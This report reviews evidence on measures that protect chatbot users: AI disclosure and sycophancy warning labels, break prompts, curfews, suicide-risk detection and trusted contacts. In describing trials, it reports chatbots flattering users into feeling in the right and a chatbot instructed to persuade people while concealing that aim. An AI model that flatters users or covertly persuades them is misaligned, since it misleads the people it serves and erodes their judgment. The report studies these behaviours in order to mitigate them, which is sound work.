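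A result that isn't statistically significant may mean that a label has no effect, or that the trial was too small to detect one. To distinguish these cases, Ibrahim and colleagues decided in advance that 0.15 was the smallest effect worth caring about. They would count a result as evidence of no meaningful effect only if its 95% confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, excluded an improvement that large.

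An improvement of 0.15 would move the average user from the middle of the unlabelled group to roughly its 56th percentile. The table shows the rule applied to all six results. The relevant end of the interval is the lower one for feeling in the right, because a decrease counts as an improvement, and the upper one for willingness to make amends.

| Outcome | Label | Effect (d) | 95% interval | Rules out an improvement of 0.15? |
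|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling in the right | Basic | −0.05 | −0.15 to +0.06 | Borderline |
| Feeling in the right | Sycophancy | −0.08 | −0.19 to +0.03 | No |
| Feeling in the right | Impact | −0.09 | −0.20 to +0.02 | No |
| Willingness to make amends | Basic | +0.03 | −0.08 to +0.14 | Yes |
| Willingness to make amends | Sycophancy | +0.06 | −0.05 to +0.17 | No |
| Willingness to make amends | Impact | −0.01 | −0.12 to +0.09 | Yes |

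Only two of the six results clearly rule out a small benefit, and both concern willingness to make amends. After rounding, the basic label's result for feeling in the right is on the threshold for ruling one out. The trial therefore gives fairly good evidence that the basic label does not help here, but an explicit warning might still make people slightly less sure that they were right.

This weakens the claim in the paper's title. The sycophancy label lowered perceived objectivity by 0.11, which was significant, and the impact label lowered people's sense of being right by 0.09, which wasn't, but the two effects are almost the same size. The researchers compared each label with no label, but didn't test whether the labels changed perceptions more than they changed influence. The best evidence that they did is the impact label's result on making amends, where trust fell but willingness to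 repair the conflict didn't change.

Still, the wide intervals offer operators little reassurance, because even the most favourable end of any of them is only 0.20. The trial also recorded what people said immediately after one conversation, not whether they apologised the following week. Every participant used the sycophantic chatbot, so we can't tell how much of the harm a label would have to undo.

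### Why a warning might lower trust but not influence

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that warning labels affect people's considered judgment of the chatbot, while flattery works by making people feel understood, and the labels did not change that feeling. They cite older research in which flattery influenced even people who recognised it as insincere.

A general warning may not feel personal. People readily accept that a bias affects others but doubt that it affects them. Users who think they are right can easily dismiss a banner saying that the chatbot may agree with them when they are wrong. *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (2026) cites evidence that users are unlikely to notice sycophancy as it happens, so they may not connect the banner with the reply underneath it.

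The problem may extend beyond personal disputes. Ibrahim and colleagues cite a study by Marvel and Ju (2026), *Inoculating citizens against sycophancy in large language models*, in which warning labels failed to reduce the overconfidence that sycophantic AI causes in political discussions.

### Telling users what the chatbot is trying to do

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr had more success with a different kind of notice. Their participants chatted for two to six turns with a chatbot that argued for a policy, as a political campaign's chatbot might. The researchers had instructed it to persuade with facts and evidence and to hide that it was trying to persuade. One group saw no label, and a second saw a prominent AI label. A third saw the same label along with the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to conceal its purpose.

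Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale without a label and by 13.1 points with the AI label. The researchers could rule out a difference of more than 3.7 points in either direction (d = 0.15), which makes this null result firmer than most of those in the sycophancy trial. When people also saw the instructions, the increase fell to 6.3 points.

Some notices change what people believe. In an experiment with 2,144 Americans, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, similarly found that portraying ChatGPT as politically biased made it less persuasive. The effective message in both experiments gave people a reason to doubt the particular speaker, whereas an AI label only told them what they already knew.

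The sycophancy warning may have done less because it described something the chatbot "may" do, while Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's notice quoted what the chatbot had been instructed to do. It may also be easier to discount an argument about housing policy than a compliment about yourself. The two trials differ in too many ways to tell which of these differences matters.

Operators of companion chatbots can't simply copy the successful notice either. The operator of a campaign's chatbot can quote its written instructions, but a companion's tendency to flatter may come from training and not appear in any instructions. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also point out that the honesty of a notice about purpose depends on the company that writes it, and they want such notices to be binding and open to audit.

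Greater scepticism isn't always good for the user. DiGiuseppe and Robison's participants were discussing their own economic misconceptions, and the suggestion of bias made ChatGPT less effective at correcting them. A warning strong enough to protect someone from flattery might also lead them to dismiss sound advice to see a doctor.

### Can reminders do harm?

Linnea Laestadius of the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee and Celeste Campos-Castillo of Michigan State University think that reminders could make matters worse. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* summarises the opinion paper they published in February 2026. They cite studies showing that people who become attached to a chatbot do so knowing it isn't human, and they describe two ways a reminder could backfire.

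Reminding users that a chatbot is a machine could make them more attached to it by encouraging them to confide. Many people tell chatbots things they wouldn't tell a friend because a machine won't judge them or gossip, and confiding tends to increase closeness, whoever the listener is.

Telling users that they are talking to an AI may also cause distress. Some users draw comfort from a chatbot but are sad that it isn't a person, which researchers have called a "bittersweet paradox". Telling an isolated person that their only source of support isn't human may make them feel more alone. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo fear that, in the most extreme cases, it could contribute to suicidal thoughts in someone who wants to join the chatbot in its own reality. They point to a young person who expressed that wish in a final message before dying by suicide.

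They base this argument on related studies and individual cases, not on a trial of reminders. Independent research supports some steps in the argument. In *Attachment Styles and AI Chatbot Interactions Among College Students* (2026), students described AI as a safe, low-risk place to express emotions. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) reports that confiding in an AI companion made some users more aware that nobody in their lives offered comparable support. But these users became more aware of this without any reminder, so the finding doesn't show that a reminder would increase that awareness.

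If reminders don't reduce attachment because users already know that they are talking to an AI, it's also not obvious how the same reminders could have strong effects in the other direction. The best reply is that a reminder can draw someone's attention to something they already know. For example, a badly timed mention of her husband's death can still hurt a widow.

That reply makes the risk of distress plausible. It gives less support to the claim about confiding, because users already seem comfortable confiding in chatbots. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), comfort with sharing personal information averaged 68.2, compared with 41.9 to 49.5 for other measures of attachment, and was high in every condition. A reminder may not raise that comfort much further.

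If a notice can hurt lonely users by changing what they have in mind, it might sometimes help them in the same way, for example by prompting them to message a friend. Ibrahim and colleagues' trial can't settle this. The basic label didn't make people feel less understood or cared for, but the participants were new to the chatbot, and the researchers didn't measure loneliness or distress. We need a trial with people who already rely on a companion chatbot.

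### What teenagers' accounts add

Knowing that they are talking to an AI seems especially unlikely to protect teenagers. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) analysed 17,053 quotations from 3,930 Reddit posts about relationships with AI companions. Users said the companions comforted them and let them rehearse difficult conversations, but they also described dependence and trouble at school. Knowing that the companion was artificial did not stop them from feeling guilt, obligation, grief or distress.

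The posts don't show how common this is. The researchers used search terms that favoured posts about attachment and distress, so teenagers who use a companion casually and give it little thought would mostly be missing. They also didn't verify anyone's age, and instead used an AI classifier to judge from the text whether the writer was probably between 13 and 17. In a check on 1,000 posts, about 95% of the classifier's selections were correct, but it missed about a quarter of the relevant posts.

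The study suggests a reason why awareness fails. Namvarpour and colleagues trace the sense of a two-way relationship to three features of the companion: it responds to what the user says, seems to share a history with them, and comes across as a distinct individual. An AI disclosure challenges only the third. The companion still answers at any hour and, if its memory is on, still recalls details such as the name of the user's dog.

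This supports Laestadius and Campos-Castillo's claim that reminders are unlikely to prevent attachment. It provides no evidence that reminders cause harm, because the researchers studied what users knew and felt, not how they reacted to reminders.

### The case for keeping notices

Researchers who favour disclosure mostly want to improve the notices rather than show them more often. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr would keep the AI label and add a statement of purpose. Researchers writing for the Uehiro Oxford Institute doubt that the notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes" is enough to protect people from the urge to treat a chatbot as human. They suggest borrowing from methods used against misinformation, but admit that this may fail too. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo themselves accept that reminders may be useful in some contexts, and want researchers to work out which.

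A plain AI disclosure is worth keeping because it is easy to provide and some people would otherwise be deceived. But operators or legislators may count it as protection against dependence or flattery and then do less about either. Ibrahim and colleagues warn that labels may offer "a false sense of protection" and recommend changing the model as well, for instance by having it ask questions before it takes the user's side.

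### Choosing the wording, timing and placement

The trials suggest that a notice should tell users something they don't already know, which "This chatbot is AI, not human" rarely does. Higley (2026) reports in *Ask the expert* that New York's first law also requires a statement that the companion "is unable to feel human emotion". That wording is at least about the relationship, but it is also the kind most likely to upset someone who depends on the companion. Operators must include it where the law applies, but they can put something more useful next to it.

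Confidentiality is a good candidate. Campos-Castillo told Higley that companion platforms don't have the legal confidentiality protections that apply to therapists. If people confide in a chatbot because it feels safe, a notice such as "Your chats don't have the legal protection of a conversation with a doctor" addresses that reason directly. It might also deter someone who has nobody else to confide in, so an operator should test it before showing it to everyone. None of the trials above included such a notice.

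The best times to tell users that they are talking to an AI, if the aim is to prevent deception, are at the start of a conversation and whenever they seem unsure. A timed reminder reaches only users who talk for long enough, and it may interrupt them whether they are choosing a recipe or describing a miscarriage.

Operators have some freedom to avoid showing reminders at the worst moments. New York's rule, for example, sets only a maximum gap of three hours between reminders, so an operator can show one early, when the user changes the subject or returns from a break, and count the next three hours from then.

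A persistent banner reduces the problem further because it doesn't interrupt. Ibrahim and colleagues used one, as did Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, so their results are little evidence of how well pop-ups work. Pop-ups are harder to ignore, which might make them more effective or merely more annoying. Until someone compares the two, the banner is the safer choice for emotional conversations, provided that the law accepts a continuous notice in place of a repeated one, as Connecticut's apparently does.

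Laestadius wants research to establish when operators should pause reminders. The clearest case is a user who has just mentioned suicide. That person needs a route to human help, and a message about the chatbot's lack of feelings could get in the way. Where the law allows, the operator should withhold the reminder until the crisis has passed. If a reminder becomes legally due during the conversation, the operator can put the required words in small type below the crisis line's number, so that the user sees the offer of help first.

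## Limiting time: break prompts, session limits and curfews

Time limits are meant to change how much people use a chatbot, unlike notices, which are meant to change how they think about it. The mildest is the break prompt, which suggests that the user stop for a while but can be dismissed. A session limit ends or blocks use after a set time. A curfew blocks use between fixed hours, usually at night, even for someone who hasn't opened the chatbot all day.

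Some designs fall between a prompt and a lockout. An app can make users wait a minute before they carry on, ask them for a passcode, or let them postpone a limit by fifteen minutes. These designs differ mainly in how much effort it takes to continue.

### Designing a limit

An operator first has to decide whether to limit continuous use, where the count restarts after a break, or total daily use across all sessions. The operator can count only time spent in its own product. A phone's operating system can count time across apps, but not time on another device, such as a school laptop.

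Whether a time limit is on by default matters as much as the limit itself. Few teenagers turned on Instagram's optional break reminder, and chatbot users may be just as unlikely to turn on an optional limit.

The operator must also decide who can lift the limit. If users can lift it, it mostly helps those who already want to cut down. If only a parent can lift it, it can restrain a teenager who doesn't want to cut down, as long as the teenager has no other account. For adults, a limit that nobody can lift is the hardest to justify.

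### What the large chatbots show

ChatGPT has shown break prompts since August 2025. The prompt pictured in OpenAI's *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) reads, "You’ve been chatting a while — is this a good time for a break?" Its two buttons are "Keep chatting" and "This was helpful", so neither is labelled as a way to stop. OpenAI said it would show the prompt during "long sessions" and keep adjusting the timing, but it did not give an interval.

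Teenagers get more prompts. ABC7 San Francisco's *OpenAI introduces 'ChatGPT for Teens' experience amid scrutiny over child safety* (2026) reports that ChatGPT suggests a break once a teenager has been active for 90 minutes within three hours. Axios' *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) reports that some of these messages also remind teenagers they are talking to an AI.

ChatGPT's only time-based lockout is Quiet Hours, an optional curfew in its parental controls. A parent can schedule several lockout periods a day, and OpenAI doesn't let anyone change them by asking the chatbot. Malwarebytes' *ChatGPT for Teens tackles risky chats and homework shortcuts* notes that Quiet Hours work only on an account linked to a parent's.

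Character.AI had introduced alerts about time spent by March 2025, according to THE Journal's *Character.AI Rolls Out New Parental Insights Feature Amid Safety Concerns* (2025). It ended teenagers' open-ended chats months later.

China's two-hour reminder probably applies to every user. *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua, lists it separately from the pop-ups for signs of dependency.

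### Which users does a limit reach?

Suppose one person uses a chatbot four times in a day, for 45 minutes each at breakfast, at lunch, after work and in bed. Another uses it for 3 hours and 10 minutes without a break one evening. Their daily totals are almost the same, but many rules treat them very differently.

| Rule | Four 45-minute sessions | One session of 3 hours 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
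| Prompt after 3 hours of continuous use | Never | Once |
| Prompt after every hour of continuous use | Never | Three times |
| Prompt after 90 active minutes within three hours | Never, if the sessions are far apart | First prompt after 90 minutes |
| Prompt when the day's total reaches 2 hours | Once, during the third session | Once, after 2 hours |
| Lockout after 1 continuous hour or 2 hours in a day | Loses 1 hour | Loses 2 hours 10 minutes |

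Many state laws set the interval for break prompts at three hours of continuous use, so someone who returns to a chatbot throughout the day for less than an hour at a time never sees one. Hourly prompts would still miss that person, and would triple the number shown to someone who chats for hours without a break. To reach people who keep returning, an operator has to add up the time across their sessions.

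ChatGPT's rule for teenagers adds up chat time across sessions within a three-hour window. Two 45-minute sessions reach the 90-minute threshold if the gap between them is no longer than 90 minutes, so a teenager who chats from 7:00 to 7:45 and again from 8:30 to 9:15 should get a prompt at the end of the second session. A teenager who chats for 45 minutes at breakfast and 45 minutes after school won't get one, because the sessions are too far apart.

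A daily total reaches both users, but also many people who don't need it. Someone who uses an assistant for work may pass two hours before lunch. A total that resets at midnight also splits late-night use, where the limit matters most, so a conversation from 11 p.m. to 1 a.m. counts as one hour on each of two days. An operator can avoid this by counting use over the previous 24 hours or by starting the new day at 5 a.m.

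### What happens when people give up AI for two weeks

Fang and colleagues' trial did not settle whether heavy use causes harm. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either fourteen days or one day. All of them normally used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and had agreed to abstain for $40 a week.

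A browser extension blocked 36 web addresses of AI assistants and checked participants' ChatGPT histories, which would show messages sent from a phone. Someone who used a different assistant on a phone could go undetected unless they admitted it. Among those who completed the final survey, 81% of the fourteen-day group and 92% of the one-day group complied fully.

Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the fourteen-day group. That would move an average participant from the 50th percentile of loneliness to about the 46th. The fourteen-day group also reported more frequent in-person contact (0.18) and more social support (0.10). The difference in daily time spent socialising wasn't significant overall, but it grew over the two weeks. Mood, general well-being and time spent working did not change significantly.

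The result for loneliness is fragile. The reported p-value of 0.028 implies a 95% interval of roughly 0.01 to 0.19, so the true effect could be close to zero. The researchers chose their sample size to detect effects of 0.3 or more. Participants also knew which group they were in and reported their own loneliness, which could have inflated the difference.

Dropout also differed between the groups. About 26% of the one-day group missed the final survey, compared with 14% of the fourteen-day group, probably because the bonus was $80 for the longer abstention and less than $6 for the shorter one. The researchers got similar estimates after adjusting for uneven dropout, but adjustment can't rule out differences they didn't measure.

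Two weeks after the trial, the gap in loneliness was 0.16 among the 442 people who answered a follow-up survey. The fourteen-day group said they were still using AI less, but among the 326 people who shared their ChatGPT records, the two groups' use did not differ significantly. Perhaps participants had got back into the habit of asking other people for things, and kept it up after their AI use rose again.

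### What the trial implies for a break prompt

A break prompt reduces use far less than two weeks of abstention does. If a prompt cut everyone's use by 10% and the benefit were proportional to the time removed, loneliness would fall by 0.01 standard deviations. A trial would need more than 150,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect that small.

The benefit may not be proportional. The last hour before 2 a.m. could do more harm than the three hours before it, and a well-timed limit would then achieve more than this calculation suggests. But the trial does not support the idea that the heaviest users have the most to gain. Participants' self-reported daily time on AI did not predict how much their loneliness fell, although loneliness fell more among those who had had a ChatGPT account for longer.

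One possible reason is that AI replaces small occasions for contact. In their written answers, some participants described asking relatives for recipes or brainstorming with colleagues when they would normally have asked a chatbot. If that explains the fall in loneliness, the effect depends on how often people turn to AI first, because a two-minute question can replace a conversation as easily as a two-hour session can. A session limit would still allow nearly all of those short questions. This explanation is tentative because only 7.7% of the answers explicitly mentioned turning to people instead of AI.

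The participants also differed from the users legislators have in mind. Productivity was the most frequent use for 84% of them, and only 3.2% of the conversations the researchers collected concerned relationships or personal reflection. Someone who talks to an AI partner every night might gain much more from two weeks away, because they have more contact with other people to recover. They might also feel worse, at least at first, if the partner was their main source of comfort. The trial doesn't show which is more likely, and it didn't compare limits of different lengths.

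The trial strengthens the case that AI use can displace human contact, even when people use it mostly for practical tasks. It is much weaker evidence that a pop-up would restore that contact.

### Is a long session a sign of dependence?

Session length may be a poor way to identify the people whom time limits could help. In *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, Milton, Ajmani and colleagues (2026) surveyed 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 who used chatbots at least weekly, and asked whether they felt dependent on them. Feeling dependent correlated at 0.53 with how often people used chatbots, but at only 0.17 with how long they used them in one sitting. The researchers ran 80 such tests, so they set strict criteria for significance, which the second correlation didn't meet.

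The 74 people who described themselves as dependent typically used chatbots several times a day, and the others several times a week. The median session length was the same in both groups. Someone who has four 45-minute sessions in a day therefore looks more like the dependent users in this survey than someone who has one long session in an evening, but a rule based on continuous use would miss the person with shorter sessions.

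This evidence is limited in two ways. Typical sessions were short in both groups, near the bottom of a seven-point scale, so the survey provides little evidence about people who talk for three hours at a stretch. Some participants may also have called themselves dependent because they noticed how often they used a chatbot, which would produce a correlation with frequency almost by definition.

Participants mostly worried about losing the ability to write, code or make decisions unaided, and only five of the dependent ones used chatbots for companionship. Milton and colleagues suggest that policymakers consider frequency, but say their findings don't justify changing the law now.

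Operators have a commercial reason to prefer limits on session length to limits on how often people use a chatbot. When OpenAI introduced its break prompt, it said that less time in the product is often a sign of success, but also that it pays attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly. A prompt that shortens sessions without making users less likely to return costs such a company little. If frequency of use is a better warning sign than session length, such a prompt may also do little to protect users.

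### What phones, social media and games suggest

Nobody appears to have published a randomised trial of a break prompt or a session limit in a chatbot, so the nearest evidence comes by analogy from older media. In Semafor's *AI companies move to protect teens* (2026), Lauren Jonas, OpenAI's head of youth well-being, rejects the comparison, saying that "AI is not social media" and that teenagers mainly use the company's tools for schoolwork. This is a fair objection to applying conclusions about harm to chatbots, but a weaker one to applying conclusions about evasion, since a teenager can borrow a parent's login for a chatbot just as easily as for a game.

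In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues paid Americans to leave Facebook for four weeks. Participants' subjective well-being rose by about 0.09 standard deviations. The effect on loneliness in the AI trial was similar in size, though the two studies measured different things. Small average effects seem normal even when people give up a medium completely.

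**Phone time limits.** *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2022) reports a field experiment with about 2,000 American adults. Participants who received an app for setting daily limits on other apps spent about 22 minutes (16%) less a day on social media and a few other tempting apps. They could loosen a limit only from the next day, but many could postpone it when they reached it. The limits applied only to the phone. Participants had volunteered for the study and chose their own limits, so the result is evidence of how limits affect people who want them.

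**Delay screens.** The app one sec makes users wait a few seconds when they open a distracting app, then asks whether they still want to open it. *Directing Smartphone Use Through the Self-Nudge App one sec* (Grüning, Riedel and Lorenz-Spreen, 2023) followed 280 one sec users for six weeks. They gave up on 36% of their attempts to open the apps they had chosen to delay, and by the end they were making 37% fewer attempts than in the first week. These users had installed one sec themselves, and the field study had no control group, so some might have cut down anyway.

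The same researchers tested the parts of the delay screen in a separate experiment. The button for backing out had the largest effect and the delay also helped, but a message asking people to reflect did little. ChatGPT's break prompt is mostly a message. A delay screen also appears each time someone opens an app, so it suits frequent short visits better than a timer does.

In 2023 TikTok gave every teenager a default limit of 60 minutes a day, after which they had to enter a passcode to continue. NPR's *TikTok executives know about app's effect on teens, lawsuit documents allege* (2024) reported that in the company's own test, average use fell from about 108.5 minutes a day to 107, or by 1.4%. Most teenagers could enter the passcode themselves, so getting past the limit took a few seconds. TikTok's limit is the closest analogue to a chatbot's break prompt, because the company turned it on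 for teenagers who hadn't asked for it.

In November 2019, China restricted under-18s to 90 minutes of online games on most days and three hours on public holidays. Zendle, Flick and colleagues (2023) analysed more than seven billion hours of play in *No Evidence That Chinese Playtime Mandates Reduced Heavy Gaming in One Segment of the Video Games Industry*. Heavy play did not become less common after the rule. The odds of heavy play on an account in a given week rose slightly, but by less than the threshold the researchers had set in advance for a meaningful change.

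Their data did not identify players' ages, so adults' play could have hidden a fall in play among minors. Minors could also play on a relative's account and be recorded as adults. In 2021, China cut minors' allowance to one hour a day on Fridays, weekends and holidays, and large companies added face checks to catch children using adult accounts. A Chinese industry association later said that most young players were playing less than three hours a week, but it had an interest in reporting success.

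From 2011, South Korea barred under-16s from online computer games between midnight and 6 a.m. *Ex-post Evaluation of Illegalizing Juvenile Online Game after Midnight* (Lee, Kim and Hong, 2017) estimated that the ban added only about a minute and a half to adolescents' sleep each night. Children could get around the ban by registering with a parent's identity number, and it didn't cover most mobile games, which became much more popular while it was in force. The government abolished the ban at the start of 2022 and left families to request limits.

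In these studies, limits people chose for themselves worked much better than limits a company or government set for everyone. Part of the difference must be that people who install an app to restrain themselves are already trying to cut down. But the limits set by TikTok, China and South Korea were also easy to get past, with a passcode, a relative's account or another device. A curfew in one chatbot app has the same weakness as a ban that covers computers but not phones, because users can switch to another.

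### Choosing a limit

For adults, the most promising option is a daily limit that they set themselves on their total time across the operator's apps and website. The operator can offer it when someone has just used the chatbot heavily, instead of leaving it in a settings menu. As in the phone experiment, it can also delay any loosening of the limit until the next day, so that people can't extend a session they had planned to end.

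An operator that shows break prompts should include a button that ends the session and saves the conversation. It could also tell users something they may not have noticed, such as "This is your ninth visit today". No trial has tested that message, but it addresses how often people visit and is no harder to build than a message about elapsed time.

Minors need a different default, because few of them will ask for a limit and many parents don't know that their children use chatbots. A curfew has a clearer purpose than a daily cap, because it protects sleep, and it interferes less with homework than a cap that runs out at 5 p.m. For an account that the operator already treats as a teenager's, it makes more sense to turn the curfew on by default and let a linked parent change the hours than to wait for a parent to set one. The Korean result suggests that the effect will be modest, since a teenager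 who is awake at 1 a.m. can usually switch to another app or site.

Any lockout also needs an exception for users in crisis. A teenager who opens a chatbot at 2 a.m. because they are thinking of suicide shouldn't find only a message saying that the chatbot will be available again at 7 a.m. The locked screen can show a crisis line and a button to call it, so the teenager can reach human help while the chat stays locked.

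## Detecting users at risk and adding friction

A time limit applies to everyone who reaches it, whatever state they are in. An operator could instead look for users who seem to be in trouble, and offer help, slow the conversation down or alert someone only for those users. This spares everyone else, but the operator has to recognise the right people, and most of the users a detector flags won't be in danger.

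### Who counts as vulnerable?

People can be vulnerable because of their age, a lasting condition or how they feel at the moment. Age checks make errors, but age is still the easiest of these to establish because it changes slowly and the operator can store the result.

Chatbots are probably riskier for people with certain conditions. Dohnány and colleagues point out that people with psychosis tend to form confident beliefs on little evidence, so they may give a chatbot's agreement too much weight. People with autistic traits may be more likely to attribute human qualities to a chatbot. An operator rarely knows about a diagnosis, and asking everyone would mean storing health data about millions of people who need no protection. But because a condition lasts, a user who wants extra safeguards can declare it once in the settings.

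A momentary state of risk is the hardest to detect. A suicidal crisis can begin and end within hours, in someone with no diagnosis, and the operator may have only a few typed lines to go on. Even among people at high risk, intent comes and goes. Coppersmith, Bentley and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Real-Time Tool for Promoting Crisis Resource Use for Suicide Risk (ResourceBot)*, followed 74 American adults who had all had suicidal thoughts in the past week. For two weeks, a phone app asked them six times a day how strongly they intended to kill themselves, and offered help whenever the answer was above 1 on a scale from 0 to 10. The app offered help 221 times, to 36 people. The other 38 never reported intent above 1, although some may have skipped the survey at their worst moments. A permanent "at risk" label on all 74 accounts would have been wrong most of the time.

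Predicting who will later attempt suicide is harder still. According to a press release carried by Scimex (2025), a review found that machine-learning algorithms built to predict suicide and self-harm among patients did no better than older questionnaires and raised many false alarms. A chatbot operator's task is more manageable if it looks only for what a user is expressing now.

### From a signal to a response

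Detection usually takes four steps:

1. The system picks up a signal, either in the text ("I've written the letters") or in the pattern of use, such as a sudden run of conversations at 4 a.m.
2. A classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, scores the conversation and raises an alert if the score passes a threshold.
3. A second check confirms or dismisses the alert. Another model can do this, or a human reviewer, or the operator can simply ask the user.
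4. The product responds, for example by showing a helpline number.

Koko, a peer-support app where users posted about their troubles and others replied, went through all four steps in 2017. Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock describe in *Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment and Intervention Platform* how its classifiers scored each post within a fraction of a second. If their confidence was above 95%, the system acted on the result. Otherwise three trained moderators judged the post, which took 77 seconds on average. The app then messaged the flagged users, asked what was troubling them and let them report a mistake. About a third said they weren't in crisis, and nearly half of those said they had been posting about someone else.

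Dohnány and colleagues warn that classifiers can miss beliefs that harden slowly and may also do worse with unusual language, such as the disordered speech of psychosis or mania. A detector may therefore be least reliable for some of the people who most need it. Patterns of use don't depend on wording, but they can flag people who aren't at risk, such as a nurse on night shifts who chats at 4 a.m.

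### Why most alerts are wrong

Conversations about suicidal plans are a small share of all use. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.15% of ChatGPT users in a given week, or about 1,500 in every million, have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent.

Suppose a detector has 90% sensitivity, which means it flags 90% of those 1,500 people, and 99% specificity, which means it leaves 99% of everyone else unflagged.

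| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signs of suicidal planning | 1,350 | 150 | 1,500 |
| No such signs | 9,985 | 988,515 | 998,500 |
| Total | 11,335 | 988,665 | 1,000,000 |

Only 1,350 of the 11,335 alerts, or about 12%, are correct. As in the age-check example, even a low error rate produces many false alarms when the group being detected is much smaller than the rest. OpenAI gives the example of a highly accurate test for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, which may still flag more healthy people than sick ones.

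The same problem makes the 0.15% figure uncertain. Simply counting this detector's alerts would give a rate of 1.1%, more than seven times too high. OpenAI says its estimates may change materially as its methods improve.

A vendor's accuracy figures can mislead for the same reason. In testing, Koko's classifiers had a sensitivity of 64% and a specificity of 98%, and 90% of the posts they flagged were real crises. Those figures imply that roughly a fifth of the test posts were crises. If only 0.15% were, with the same sensitivity and specificity, about 5% of the flagged posts would be real crises. An operator buying a detector should ask how common real cases were in the test data.

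Detection is much easier in a product that attracts people in distress. *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation* reports on a mental-health chatbot whose users answered screening questions about suicide. Of those who completed the screening, 13% of a general group and 20.5% of a group with clinical symptoms screened positive. A positive screen covers more than explicit planning, so these rates aren't directly comparable with OpenAI's. But if 13% of users were truly at risk, 93% of the example detector's alerts would be correct.

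### Matching the response to the alert

For a general-purpose assistant, the first alert justifies only a response that does little harm if the alert is wrong, and more intrusive responses need a second check. Showing a crisis line to 9,985 people who don't need it is a small nuisance, but sending police to their homes would do serious harm.

Suppose the second check confirms 90% of the real cases and wrongly confirms 5% of the false alarms. That leaves 1,215 real cases and about 499 false ones, so 71% of the confirmed alerts are correct. But the check also dismisses another 135 people who were showing signs of planning. They will at least have seen a crisis line if the operator showed one after the first alert.

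The table lists the main responses, roughly from the least to the most intrusive. The last column gives what OpenAI describes for ChatGPT.

| Response | What a false alarm costs | Needs a second check? | In ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis-line banner | A moment's annoyance | No | Yes, with local helplines |
| Button to call or text a crisis line | The same, since the user decides | No | Not specified |
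| Pause in the conversation | Losing the conversation for a while | Yes, if the user can't skip it | Break prompts only |
| Alert to a trusted contact | A worried friend and a lost secret | Yes | Yes, for adults who set it up |
| Human review | A stranger reads a private conversation | Yes, by a stricter classifier | Yes, before any alert to a contact |
| Call to emergency services | Police or paramedics at the door | Yes, by a person | Encourages the user to call |

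Human review ranks above alerting a trusted contact because a reviewer sees the conversation, while the contact gets only a short notice. The review also has to come first, since the reviewer decides whether to send the notice. The table leaves out ChatGPT's practice of moving some sensitive conversations to safer models because that isn't a user-side measure.

Other operators of companion chatbots need at least a way to refer users to help, because all twelve state laws compared earlier require a crisis protocol.

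Operators of the largest products could not review every alert. NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) estimates from OpenAI's data that more than a million people a week discuss suicide and self-harm with ChatGPT. If the detector in the example found that many real cases, it would raise more than 7 million alerts a week. An operator can instead review only the most serious alerts, or only those a reviewer could act on, such as by notifying a contact.

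Reviewers also make mistakes. When OpenAI asked clinicians to judge whether ChatGPT's replies in sensitive conversations were desirable, the clinicians agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time. Judging whether a user is in danger is a different task, but reviewers probably wouldn't agree much more often on the harder cases.

Calling emergency services is the most questionable step for a chatbot operator. 988 Lifeline's *Safety Processes on Social Media*, guidance from the US crisis line for people who run online communities, recommends calling 911 if someone may be at imminent risk. But a chatbot operator may not know where the user is, and sending responders to the wrong address wastes time and frightens strangers. Fear of the police also keeps some people from asking for help.

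### Trusted contacts

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) explains how the company's alerts for adults work. The user names another adult, who has a week to accept. If the software later detects a serious concern about self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. Much as with parental alerts, if trained reviewers agree that the concern is serious, the contact receives a brief message without any of the chat.

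This design avoids several of the problems with parental alerts. The user picks the contact, so someone with a violent father can name a friend. Warning the user first also lets them reach out before anyone else does. However, users can remove their contact at any time, so someone determined to avoid help can presumably remove theirs just when the feature matters most.

The larger weakness is that people have to find the feature before they need it. NPR's reporter, her editor and several other users had never seen it mentioned. A colleague who signed up as a new user wasn't told about it either, and when they asked ChatGPT, it first suggested they were thinking of another app. The feature also didn't work in voice conversations. OpenAI told NPR that the feature had seen "good adoption" but gave no numbers.

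OpenAI said that ChatGPT may suggest setting up a contact when someone is already struggling. That may be too late, partly because the contact has to accept an invitation first. Jennifer Lockman, a psychologist who runs a suicide prevention clinic, told NPR that people seriously considering suicide often believe they are a burden on others. Someone who believes that is unlikely to give a friend's phone number. Holly Wilcox of Johns Hopkins University would ideally offer the feature to all users before any emergency, as a doctor's office does when it asks for an emergency contact. An operator can add that question to sign-up at almost no cost.

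Ursula Whiteside, who heads a suicide prevention nonprofit, ran focus groups with people who had lived through suicidal thoughts or attempts. They wanted to be able to choose a contact while they were thinking clearly. These people already attended peer support groups, so they may be more willing than most to let others know when they are at risk.

### Do people use a crisis line when a screen suggests it?

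Crisis lines seem to help people who call. The review *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures* found nine studies of telephone lines, all of which reported less suicidal distress after the call. Several compared callers' distress before and after, so part of the improvement might have happened without the call.

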